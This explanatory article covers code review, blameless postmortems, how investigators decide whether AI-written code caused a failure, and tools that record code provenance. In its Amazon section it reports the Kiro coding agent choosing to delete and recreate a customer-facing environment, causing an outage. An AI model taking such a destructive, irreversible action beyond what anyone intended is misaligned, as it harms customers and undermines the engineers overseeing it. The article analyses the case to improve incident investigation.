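# Postmortems and code review when an AI model wrote the failing code

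## How software teams review changes and investigate failures

Code review and postmortems are two of the main ways software teams check their work. In code review, colleagues read a proposed change to a program before it takes effect. A postmortem is a written account of a failure that covers what happened, why, and what the team will change. Both practices took shape when people wrote all the code. In 2026, AI models write much of it, and at some companies most of it. When some of that code fails, the team has to establish what caused the failure, how the model came to write the code, who read it before release, and who is accountable for it.

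That model usually works as a coding agent, which means it runs in a loop with tools that let it read a code base (all of a program's source files), edit files, run commands and submit changes. Software teams developed their procedures for reviewing changes and investigating failures before coding agents existed.

### From commit to release

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants the checkout page to refuse expired discount codes. The developer edits a private copy of the code and saves the edits as a commit, which records the lines added and removed, the author's name, the time and a short message about the purpose. Version-control software, usually Git, keeps the commits in order, so anyone can later look up which commit introduced a given line. The developer then opens a pull request, which submits one or more commits for review before they join the shared code.

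On most teams, opening the pull request starts automated tests, which are small programs that feed known inputs to the new code and compare the results with the expected ones. One test might enter a discount code that expired yesterday and check that the page refuses it. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If nobody considered shoppers in other time zones, the page may turn away a customer in Lisbon whose discount is valid for another hour, and every test will still pass.

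People read the change as well. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. The change's author or a tool picks one or more reviewers, who inspect the changed lines and comment on them. The author replies and revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. Merging a pull request means accepting it into the shared code. Users get the merged code with the next release, which may come minutes or months later.

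When a release causes a failure, the quickest remedy is often to undo it before anyone understands the fault. Teams can do this with a revert, which is a new change that undoes an earlier one, or a rollback, which puts the previous release back into service. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, describes an engineer who had tested a release thoroughly but saw it take down a critical service through an unexpected interaction. The engineer rolled the release back immediately, and the outage lasted four minutes.

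Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that, in a sample of public GitHub projects, about 14% of merged pull requests by human authors had received no human review. This share held steady over time and provides a baseline for judging claims that teams merge AI-written code without reading it.

### What review was for

Code review began as a much more formal process. In the 1970s, developers held code inspections, which were in-person meetings with assigned roles such as moderator (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026, *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*). In the 1990s and 2000s, some teams took up pair programming, in which two developers discuss the code as they write it. As teams spread across sites, the discussion moved to online tools that let the author and reviewer take part at different times.

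Code review still takes a fair part of the working week. The 100 developers whom Dorner and colleagues surveyed at five companies between December 2024 and November 2025 reported a median of about three hours a week. In summer 2026, Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at one large multinational, where the median developer reported six to ten hours. The difference is not good evidence that review time doubled, because the 2026 survey included only people who had commented in the company's code repositories in the previous six weeks.

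The obvious purpose of code review is to find defects. Newman and colleagues also list improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes, and sharing ownership. Whoever reviews the discount change learns how the checkout page works and can repair it while the change's author is on holiday. Shared ownership means that the team treats the code as its own instead of leaving each piece to whoever wrote it. Agarwal and colleagues add onboarding new members and governance, which means controlling what enters the shared code.

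Reviewers catch more maintainability problems than functional defects. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius classified the problems that reviewers had found in industrial and student code. About three quarters concerned maintainability, such as confusing names, duplicated logic, poor structure and missing explanation. These problems make the next change harder but don't affect the program's visible behaviour. About a quarter were functional defects, which a user could run into. A team that uses review mainly to prevent outages is therefore relying on it for what it does less often, although research on project histories, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, links participation in review to the later quality of the software.

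How much a reviewer finds depends on their attention, which is limited. The size of a change and how widely it is spread across files affect both the reviewer's load and the chance of spotting a fault. Review records show little about how much attention a change received, since an approval looks the same after an hour's reading as after ten seconds. Counting comments is only of limited help, because discussion threads have long mixed human remarks with automatic messages from testing services and other bots, which Agarwal and colleagues warn can inflate the apparent effort.

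### The blameless postmortem

Some faults get past both tests and reviewers. Site reliability engineers, who use software engineering methods to keep large online services running, developed the best-known way of studying the resulting failures, the postmortem. Google defines a postmortem as a written record of what happened, how much harm it did, how the engineers contained or fixed the problem, its root cause or causes, and what the team will do to prevent a recurrence.

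Teams decide in advance which incidents call for a postmortem. Common triggers at Google are user-visible downtime beyond a set threshold, any data loss, intervention by the on-call engineer, a slow recovery, and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person had to discover the problem. The four-minute outage would qualify because the rollback counts as an intervention. Anyone with a stake in the service can also ask for a postmortem.

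The investigators normally begin by assembling a timeline from system logs, alerts, chat messages and the version-control history. It shows when the faulty change was merged, when it reached users, when the first alert fired and who did what next. They use the timeline to identify the contributing factors, the conditions without which the failure would have been less likely or less severe. Then they write corrective actions, such as a new test or a slower release procedure, and give each a priority. At Google, senior engineers review the draft to check whether the team collected the key data, assessed the full impact, investigated the cause deeply enough and planned adequate corrective actions. The team then shares the finished document with everyone in the company who could learn from it.

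In a "blameless" postmortem, investigators assume that everyone involved had good intentions and acted properly on the information they had, and ask why that information was wrong or incomplete. Engineers who expect punishment keep quiet about problems, and the organisation loses the evidence it needs to prevent the next failure. Punishment also does not fix whatever made the mistake easy to make. Google traces the approach to health care and aviation, where mistakes can be fatal.

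A blameless postmortem still identifies the actions that led to the incident and who took them, so Google concedes that it can be hard to write. Management also has to make the promise of blamelessness believable. The engineer behind the four-minute outage received two cash awards from peers for the quick rollback, then described the outage at a company-wide meeting in 2014, where thousands of colleagues, including the founders, applauded. Google credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages, but this claim rests on the company's own experience, without a comparison to support it.

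### Root causes and contributing factors

In the strict sense, a root cause is the single underlying fault that led to a failure and whose removal would have prevented it. Many practitioners doubt that failures of large systems have one, and a sample postmortem from Google, written for teaching, shows why. Medrano Llama (2022) reproduced it in slides for a conference on site reliability engineering. In the example, an imaginary Shakespeare search service went down for 66 minutes and lost an estimated 1.21 billion queries. The "Root Causes" section lists a cascading failure due to a combination of exceptionally high load and a resource leak, which happens when a program takes up memory or similar resources and fails to release them. The load came from public excitement over a newly discovered sonnet.

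The leak might have gone unnoticed for months under ordinary traffic, and the servers might have handled the extra traffic if there had been no leak. The facts don't determine which one to call *the* cause, but the choice matters because the team will probably repair what it names and leave the rest.

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain hidden faults. Because these systems have many defences, a disaster requires several faults to combine, so Cook thought it was a mistake to blame an accident on one root cause. In *The Infinite Hows* (2014), John Allspaw, an engineer known for bringing blameless postmortems to the online marketplace Etsy, objected to the popular technique of asking "why?" five times in a row. Each answer follows one cause and leaves out the others, and the chain can easily end at a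 person. Allspaw preferred to ask how things happened, which prompts people to describe the conditions they were working in.

The older term, "root cause", has some merit. A team cannot fix twenty conditions at once, and sometimes a single mistyped setting explains nearly all of a failure. Google still refers to root causes, though usually in wording that allows for several, and uses "contributing causes" in the same chapter. When a postmortem form lets the team list several causes, much of the disagreement over the two terms is about emphasis.

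Suppose the new discount code check goes live and turns away thousands of customers whose codes are still valid. The line that compares dates is wrong, but it's also true that no test covered time zones, the reviewer commented only on variable names, and the team released the change to all customers at once instead of trying it on a few. Listing all four factors is useful because each suggests a different repair, and only the first is in the code itself.

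### The author both practices took for granted

Reviewers and investigators have relied on the author being a person who remembers what the change was meant to do, can answer questions about it, and learns from the mistake.

The author's memory matters because the written record lacks detail. A commit message may read only "reject expired codes." If the reviewer asks which time zone determines expiry, the author can say whether they chose it deliberately or overlooked the question, which helps the reviewer decide where else to look. After a failure, an investigator following the blameless method needs to learn what the author knew and believed when the change seemed right, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. An engineer whose time zone mistake broke the checkout page will also think about time zones next time, even without a corrective action. Google spreads such lessons by having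 new engineers re-enact old incidents, with the colleague who led the original response available to help.

People never fully met this standard, because they forget, change jobs and tidy up their reasons in hindsight. Still, the arrangement depended on them, and so did accountability, the duty to explain a change, repair it and bear the consequences if it fails. Trust between author and reviewer depended on them too. According to Dorner and colleagues, it traditionally rests on personal knowledge, shared context and identifiable contributors. The exchange of knowledge already shows signs of weakening. Newman and colleagues found that 50% of 322 developers who compared their reviewing with the time before AI-assisted authoring now considered review less valuable for learning new approaches to coding, while 28% disagreed.

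### From AI-assisted to AI-written code

"Written by AI" can describe many ways of working. Dorner and colleagues describe authorship as a continuous scale from fully human-led to fully model-led, with a second scale of the same kind for the reviewer. An AI-assisted change falls towards the human end, because a person wrote it or directed it closely with some help from a model. An AI-written change is one whose code a model mainly produced, whoever submitted it. The boundary between the two is unclear. If an agent drafts the discount check and the developer rewrites half of it, reasonable people could label the result differently.

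AI models have quickly taken on more of the work of programming. In its report *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes engineers who at first copied and pasted code the model suggested. In 2025 Claude began to run code as well, and in 2026 models began to work on their own for longer stretches. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* mentions an engineer at Anthropic who had not written a line of code in five months.

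Published figures for the share of code written by AI depend on how much AI involvement a company counts. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* puts the share of code written with the assistance of Claude Code, its coding agent, at 70–90%, which could include code that a person wrote with only a little help. Under the stricter measure in the June report, Claude authored more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrected a circulating post that had misreported this share of code as a share of staff. The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and a team that wants people to read all of it has to find time for the extra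 review.

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025. The share has since reached 75%, and human developers review the output, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

The share of code written by AI does not measure how much people directed the work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated while humans remain involved. This is consistent with a high share of AI-written code, because a model can write nearly every line of a change while a developer decides its purpose and makes corrections along the way.

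## When an AI-written component can be called the cause of a failure

When a model writes four fifths of the code a company merges, nearly every failure will involve some of that code, so its presence alone doesn't make the model a cause. News reports of outages "caused by AI" also tend to conflate four different situations, each of which needs a different fix.

### Four kinds of AI involvement

The online shop with the faulty discount check can illustrate all four.

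| Kind of involvement | At the online shop | Question for the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in AI-written code | A model wrote the line that compares the dates wrongly | Would a person with the same task, tests and reviewers have released a similar fault? |
| Destructive action by an agent | A coding agent with orders to remove expired codes deletes every code | Would a person with the same permissions have deleted them all? |
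| Wrong advice | An engineer asks a model how to switch the check off, follows the answer and takes down the checkout page | Would the engineer have made the same mistake after asking a colleague or reading the manual? |
| Unfounded suspicion | A network cable fails in the week the shop starts using a coding agent | Would anything have gone differently without AI? |

A defect calls for better tests or closer review, while a destructive action calls for narrower permissions. Wrong advice may come from an old document that someone needs to correct. If suspicion of the AI tool is unfounded, stricter rules for such tools will not help prevent the next failure. An incident can also combine several of these kinds, as when an agent writes a faulty clean-up script and then runs it.

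### The counterfactual test

Each question in the table tests whether the failure would have happened if a person had done the same step under the same permissions and checks. If a person would have been just as likely to cause the failure, the use of a model is not a contributing factor, but the permissions and checks remain contributing factors.

Whether the failure would still have happened if a person had done the model's step depends on how the investigator describes that step. If the step is typing the exact line that compares the dates wrongly, the answer is always yes, because a computer runs that line the same way whoever typed it, and the test could never implicate a model. If the step is writing a check that rejects expired codes, the answer depends on how often engineers and the model each forget about time zones when given the same instructions. The broader description is the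 useful one because it holds the task, permissions and checks fixed but lets the person choose differently.

Because the test compares one step with one step, it also doesn't account for the volume of work. An agent may finish fifty tasks in the time a person needs for one, so a team can have more failures even if each task is no riskier than before.

For a single incident, the answer is usually a guess about probabilities, because nobody can go back and give the agent's task to an engineer instead. Two disputes at Amazon show how much people can disagree as a result.

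### Amazon's Kiro incident, December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing business, and Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon uses and sells. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that in mid-December AWS engineers had let Kiro change a system used by customers. The agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", roughly the set of servers and settings on which the system ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Standard's account of the story.

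The newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, cites employees who said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. It adds that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. It also includes part of Amazon's reply, which said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

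Amazon then published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". Amazon says the interruption was brief, without giving a duration, and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service that lets customers track their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It also says no customers contacted it about the interruption. Amazon does not dispute the report that Kiro carried out the change.

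The two sides also disagree about a second incident. The Financial Times reported at least two outages involving AI tools. Amazon told the newspaper that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and in its rebuttal it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both of Amazon's statements can be true if the second incident happened in some other internal system, but someone who read only the rebuttal might conclude there had been no second incident.

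Amazon's defence is a counterfactual argument that the same issue could have occurred "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is true of the deletion itself, since an engineer with the same permissions who deleted the environment would have caused the same interruption. But it leaves open whether an engineer with the same task would have chosen to delete anything. If that was unlikely, the agent's choice contributed to the failure, and so did the permissions that let the agent carry it out.

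Amazon's fix fits this reading. The company made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. A second person can stop a bad deletion whether an engineer or an agent proposes it, so Amazon would have had good reason to add this check even if no AI tool had been involved.

The label "AI incident" can hide these distinctions. The OECD's incident monitor lists the event as one, and the AI-generated summary in its entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), describes "unauthorized changes" by Kiro. According to the Financial Times, however, engineers had allowed the agent to make changes, and Amazon says the engineer's permissions were too broad. The agent did something that the system allowed but nobody had meant to permit, rather than breaking through a restriction.

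If most engineers use a tool every week, it will be present in many incidents by chance. Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro among employees, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Engadget also mentions a far more serious AWS outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and disrupted services such as Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

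### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week. The longest lasted about six hours and kept millions of customers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The Financial Times again linked the failures to AI, this time citing an internal document.

Amazon prepared a document for a meeting led by the senior vice president in charge of its e-commerce infrastructure. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions.

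Amazon responded in another public statement that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that the outages were unrelated, that AWS was not involved, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

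Amazon's response to the outages was also disputed. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* relayed a report that Amazon had made a previously voluntary weekly meeting compulsory for the developers involved, and that experienced staff would have to review AI-assisted changes before approval. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer to sign off on such changes, and it described the meeting as a regular weekly review.

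If Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* is right, Amazon did tighten its controls on code. A temporary reset for code in general would be consistent with Amazon's denial, which covers only new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools.

Differences in scope also explain much of the apparent contradiction over causes. The early document described a pattern over several months, while Amazon's denial covers a few outages in one week. The document referred to AI-assisted changes, which include code that a person wrote with some help, while Amazon denied that any incident involved AI-written code. Both statements could therefore be true. The deletion doesn't settle the matter, because the reports don't establish whether an editor removed the claim because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

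The incident that Amazon acknowledges belongs under wrong advice. Amazon says that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have, but the same statement traces the error to an AI tool's advice. Under the counterfactual test, that advice is a contributing factor, alongside the outdated wiki page and the weak safeguards, unless the engineer would have made the same mistake by reading the page directly. That might have happened if the page plainly gave the wrong instruction. But a reader might have noticed the page's age, and Amazon's word "inferred" suggests that the tool may have drawn a conclusion that the page didn't contain. Amazon has since updated its internal guidance.

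### The outages of November 2026

Eight months later, suspicion of AI spread much further on less evidence. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November 2026, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide the next day. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines then had problems too. Edwards (2026) reported in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* that Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, had suggested on television that programs able to write and change code could be responsible. Mullin attributed the idea to an unnamed technology expert.

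On 13 November Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" and came from an earlier network capacity upgrade, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Two days later, Microsoft's preliminary report instead traced the failure to a defect in a July update. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that the update went to gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to services such as email. Under heavy load, processes on a server queued for the same internal resource, and the queue used up the server's processor time and memory.

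Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mostly on machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was milder. When some servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. An ordinary rollback would not have fixed the problem quickly because the defect was months old, so engineers had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour.

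In its final report, Microsoft (2026) names three conditions that triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from its Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. According to Microsoft, these conditions together were within normal limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. The defect would also have caused no disruption without these conditions, since it had done no visible harm for more than three months. The impact lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

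Microsoft denied AI involvement before it had publicly identified the July defect, so its denial is weak evidence about whether a person or an AI model wrote the July code. Commentators have made opposite assumptions. Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, blames companies that replaced experienced developers with model-generated code. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, treats the failed systems as ones that people had written, reviewed and tested "the old way". Neither assumption follows from Microsoft's account. The suspicion that AI was involved lacks support, but nobody has ruled it out.

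The aviation failure is a clearer example of suspicion without a basis. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds disrupted old air traffic control equipment at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres. Departures stopped at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA traced the excess traffic to a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites.

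The organisations involved disagree about the roles of equipment, settings and monitoring in the failure. L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. The router's maker said its device had worked as the installer configured it. Both statements appear in Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). At a Senate hearing, transportation secretary Sean Duffy named a router error and inadequate network monitoring as contributing factors, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. The investigation may still change the details, but none of these explanations involves an AI model.

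Coincidence also made the week look more mysterious than it was. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Downdetector, which collects outage reports from users, received nearly six million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. But Walker also reports only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones, whom Walker quotes, saw cascading failures of a decades-old kind that had nothing to do with AI-written code.

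AI may have contributed less directly. According to a report described in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), bank executives and the National Security Agency told members of Congress that hurried repairs were behind the outages. On this account, AI models had found so many security flaws that organisations tried to fix too many at once. That pressure is plausible, because the number of flaws fixed in Microsoft's monthly update had risen from about 170 to about 1,400 in a year. But the claim rests on three unnamed people and doesn't fit L3Harris's explanation of the ground stop. Such a cause would also fall outside the four kinds, because the models would have found the flaws correctly and people would have caused the outages while fixing them.

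### Base rates and the risk ratio

Judging whether AI-written code is more dangerous than human-written code requires knowing how much of the code AI writes (the base rate), even if every incident has been classified perfectly.

Let *s* be the share of all changes that AI wrote, and *f* the share of incidents that came from an AI-written change. The failure rate of AI-written changes is proportional to *f*/*s*, and that of human-written changes to (1 − *f*)/(1 − *s*). Dividing one by the other gives the risk ratio:

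**risk ratio = (*f*/*s*) / ((1 − *f*)/(1 − *s*))**

A ratio above 1 means that an AI-written change is more likely to cause an incident than a human-written one, and a ratio below 1 means it is less likely. The ratio is 1 when *f* equals *s*.

Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes in a year and has 100 incidents. AI wrote 9,000 of the changes (*s* = 0.90), and those changes caused 85 of the incidents (*f* = 0.85). About 0.94% of the AI-written changes caused an incident (85 out of 9,000), compared with 1.5% of the human-written changes (15 out of 1,000). The risk ratio is about 0.63, so an AI-written change was about 37% less likely to cause an incident than a human-written one, even though AI-written changes caused most of the incidents.

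The opposite can happen while AI use is still low. If AI writes 10% of the changes at a second company but accounts for 20% of the incidents, its changes are 2.25 times as risky as those written by people. A newspaper could still accurately report that people caused four out of five of the company's failures.

When AI writes nearly everything, misclassifying a few incidents can change the ratio a lot, because the human-written group is so small. In the first example, moving five incidents from the AI group to the human group lowers the ratio from 0.63 to 0.44, and moving five the other way raises it to 1. Missing labels can easily cause errors of this size. *f* and *s* must also count the same thing. If *s* is the share of AI-written changes, *f* shouldn't include incidents in which an engineer followed bad advice. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is a share of code, so it can't be used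 as a share of changes without further information.

Even an accurate ratio doesn't show what would happen if engineers and agents swapped tasks. Engineers may keep the most delicate changes for themselves, which would make human-written code look worse than it is. They may also give agents large, tedious changes that touch many files, which would make AI-written code look worse than it is. A fair comparison needs changes of similar size and difficulty in similar parts of the system.

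A low ratio can also coincide with more outages. Suppose a team used to write everything by hand and now merges eight times as many changes, 90% of them AI-written. If each AI-written change carries 0.63 times the risk of a human-written one, and the human risk stays the same, the team will have about 5.3 times as many incidents. The one-step counterfactual test leaves out this increase, even though customers notice the total number of incidents more than the risk per change.

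Amazon's statement about March gives too little information to calculate a ratio. Amazon says that none of the few outages that week involved AI-written code, so *f* is zero for the week. If there were four outages, AI wrote a quarter of the changes, and AI-written and human-written changes were equally risky, the chance that none of the outages came from AI-written code would still be about 32%. A week with no such outages is therefore weak evidence that AI-written code is safe, just as the high *f* in the example was poor evidence that it was dangerous.

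### Surveys of AI-caused incidents

Industry surveys usually measure something less closely related to risk than *f*. Harness, which sells tools for releasing software, paid for and published a survey of 900 engineers and technical managers, *The State of AI in Software Engineering* (2025). Of those surveyed, 72% said their organisation had suffered at least one production incident because of AI-generated code.

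A company that releases code every day can easily have at least one incident caused by AI-written code, even if each change is unlikely to cause one. If each AI-written change has a probability *p* of causing an incident, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one incident in *n* changes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a risk of one in a thousand and 2,000 changes, the chance is about 86%. It would be the same if people had written the changes with the same failure rate. The survey figure may therefore reflect how much AI-written code companies release more than how bad the code is. It also depends on respondents' judgement of what caused each failure, and the Amazon disputes show how much such judgements can differ.

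Aikido Security, which sells tools for finding security flaws, paid for another survey, *State of AI in Security & Development 2026*. About one in five of its 450 respondents reported a serious security incident linked to AI-written code. This lower figure doesn't really conflict with Harness's, since serious security incidents are much rarer than ordinary production incidents. Both sponsors sell protection against the problems their surveys describe, which is a reason to check how they worded the questions but doesn't make the answers false.

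DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has a better design because it asks people separately how much they use AI and how well their software releases go, so respondents don't have to decide whether AI caused a particular outage. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, which reflects how often releases fail or need unplanned repairs. The 2025 report, with nearly 5,000 respondents, found that AI use was now associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability. Google funds this research and sells AI coding tools, so the finding of lower stability runs against its commercial interest. The finding is still a correlation, and teams that adopt AI may also start releasing larger changes or rushing their tests, either of which could lower stability.

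### Comparing defects in AI-written and human-written code

Researchers can avoid the argument over what caused an outage by inspecting the code itself. Two early experiments compared code written with and without help from versions of Codex, an OpenAI model first released in 2021, and reached different conclusions. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, and those with the assistant wrote less secure code. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, and the assisted group's rate of critical security bugs was at most about 10% higher than the unassisted group's. Both experiments tested code that people wrote with AI help, using a model that is now several generations old.

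In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java code written by people and by three models from 2024 or earlier. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive, with more unused elements, leftover debugging code and high-risk security weaknesses. The human code had more maintainability problems. The number of samples makes these patterns fairly convincing for the models tested, but the samples were isolated pieces of code, written without the tools that let a coding agent run tests and correct its own mistakes.

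CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025) examined 470 complete pull requests from open-source projects, 320 of which showed signs of AI co-authorship. Those 320 had an average of 10.8 issues each, about 1.7 times the average of 6.5 in the rest. The models were whichever ones the contributors were using in 2025. CodeRabbit counted the issues with its own automated code reviewer, which it sells, and a count per pull request makes larger changes look worse. The company also treated pull requests with no sign of AI as human-written, so the human group probably included some AI-written code, which would make the true difference larger. Having 1.7 times as many issues in submitted code doesn't imply 1.7 times as many outages, because tests and reviewers remove some faults before release, and many of the remaining ones never affect a user.

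## Recording which parts of the code a model wrote

CodeRabbit had to infer which pull requests AI helped write, because the projects kept no complete record. Someone investigating a single failure has the same problem. The online shop's version history shows which commit introduced the faulty discount check and whose account made it, but not whether the account's owner typed the check, asked a coding agent for it or pasted it from a chatbot.

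Provenance is the record of which person, model, instruction and later edits produced a piece of code. For the discount check, it would include the developer's request, the model's name and version, the code the model first proposed and whatever the developer changed before committing it. Memory is a poor substitute for this record. Developers in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, had trouble using existing tools to tell AI-generated code from their own. One wanted a tool that would mark the handwritten sections after a long session and show which prompts had produced the rest.

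A disclosure label such as "AI-generated" contains much less. It may be enough for a project that only wants to know whether a contributor used AI, but *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) points out that it leaves out why the code exists, which the prompt often explains. The label would be the same whether the model followed a developer's bad instruction to make codes expire at midnight in London or made that mistake itself after the developer asked for the customer's own time zone.

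Companies may also keep cryptographically signed records showing that a particular program was built from particular source files on a particular machine. This helps expose tampering between the shared code and the customer. The records cover only what happens after the source code is written, so the faulty discount check would get a valid signature whether a person or a model wrote it. Even if a log proves that a model wrote every line, the developer who merged the change may still have to explain and repair it.

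### From account names to session transcripts

The coarsest evidence that a model wrote code is the account name on the commit. GitHub's Copilot agent and Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, can commit under their own accounts, which makes their work easy to count. An agent running on a developer's laptop may commit under the developer's name.

A label on a pull request covers every commit in it, including any that a person added during review, and people often revise what agents submit. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code underwent further changes.

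A commit trailer, a structured line at the end of a commit message, is narrower because it applies to one commit. It might name Claude as co-author, for example. Whether it appears depends largely on settings. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, that Cursor lets them turn its trailer off, and that Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases. A rise in labelled commits could therefore reflect a software update rather than a change in how people work.

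Git notes can hold more detail, such as which lines came from which agent session. A note is a short text attached to a commit but stored separately, so a tool can add one without altering the commit. But developers often tidy their history before merging, for example by combining ten small commits into one. Git then creates a new commit, and the notes stay with the old ones unless a tool moves them.

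Some tools use notes like these to show the origin of each line in the editor. They extend "git blame", a standard command that finds the last commit to change a line. The most detailed record is the session transcript, which contains the instructions, model replies and tool calls from one working session. It is usually the only record of the alternatives that the developer and the model discussed.

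### How Tracybot attributes a line

Tracybot, an open-source tool from Albu and colleagues, works with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. It monitors the agent's edits as they happen and later works out who or what wrote each line.

1. Just before the agent edits any files, Tracybot saves a hidden snapshot of the developer's version. It saves another right after the edit, so the difference between them contains only the agent's changes.
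2. When the developer commits, Tracybot attaches a Git note that links the commit to its snapshots. It shares only snapshots of files in the commit, which keeps discarded experiments and private files on the developer's machine.
3. When someone wants to know where a file's lines came from, the tool rebuilds the file's history from the commits, notes and snapshots. It follows each line through that history.
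4. It filters out the developer's changes and links each remaining line to the conversation that produced it.
5. If the developer edited a block of agent-written code, Tracybot compares the old and new versions using BLEU, a score originally designed for judging machine translation. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Above 0.75, the block still counts as the agent's.

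The threshold prevents a developer from becoming the recorded author of 200 lines by reformatting them. But BLEU compares text, and a small edit can change what the code does. Suppose the agent writes a correct 20-line discount check and the developer replaces the customer's time zone with the server's. The two versions are nearly identical, so Tracybot would probably still attribute the block to the agent, although the developer introduced the fault. Conversely, a developer who renames every variable might push the score below 0.75 and become the recorded author of the model's faulty logic. The history contains the edit in both cases, so an investigator should compare the successive versions and not rely on the highlighting.

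Tracybot links each line of code to a "Tasklet", which consists of the prompt that changed the code, the planning prompts before it and the agent's replies. This grouping is useful because the final prompt may be only "go ahead". For Claude Code and Codex, however, the tool includes at most five earlier prompts that changed no files, so it can omit a decision made at the start of a long discussion.

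The evidence for the 0.75 threshold is thin. Albu and colleagues showed 24 people screenshots of five situations, and in four of them more than 83% agreed with the attribution. That suggests the rule matches intuitions about authorship, at least among these respondents, most of whom had two years' professional experience or less. None of them used the tool. Some thought the choice between "human" and "agent" was too simple for code that a model wrote and a person later changed, and asked for a layered view.

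### How Git AI differs

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, collects its evidence similarly. A small program runs before and after each agent edit. The first run marks all changes since the last check as human work, and the second marks the agent's new lines as AI-written. On commit, the tool combines these marks into a Git note that lists which session wrote which lines of each file. The note also names the agent, the model and the person involved, and links to the full session, which is stored outside Git.

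Git AI also moves its notes when developers combine, reorder or amend commits. Its documentation lists some remaining gaps, including Git's command for renaming files.

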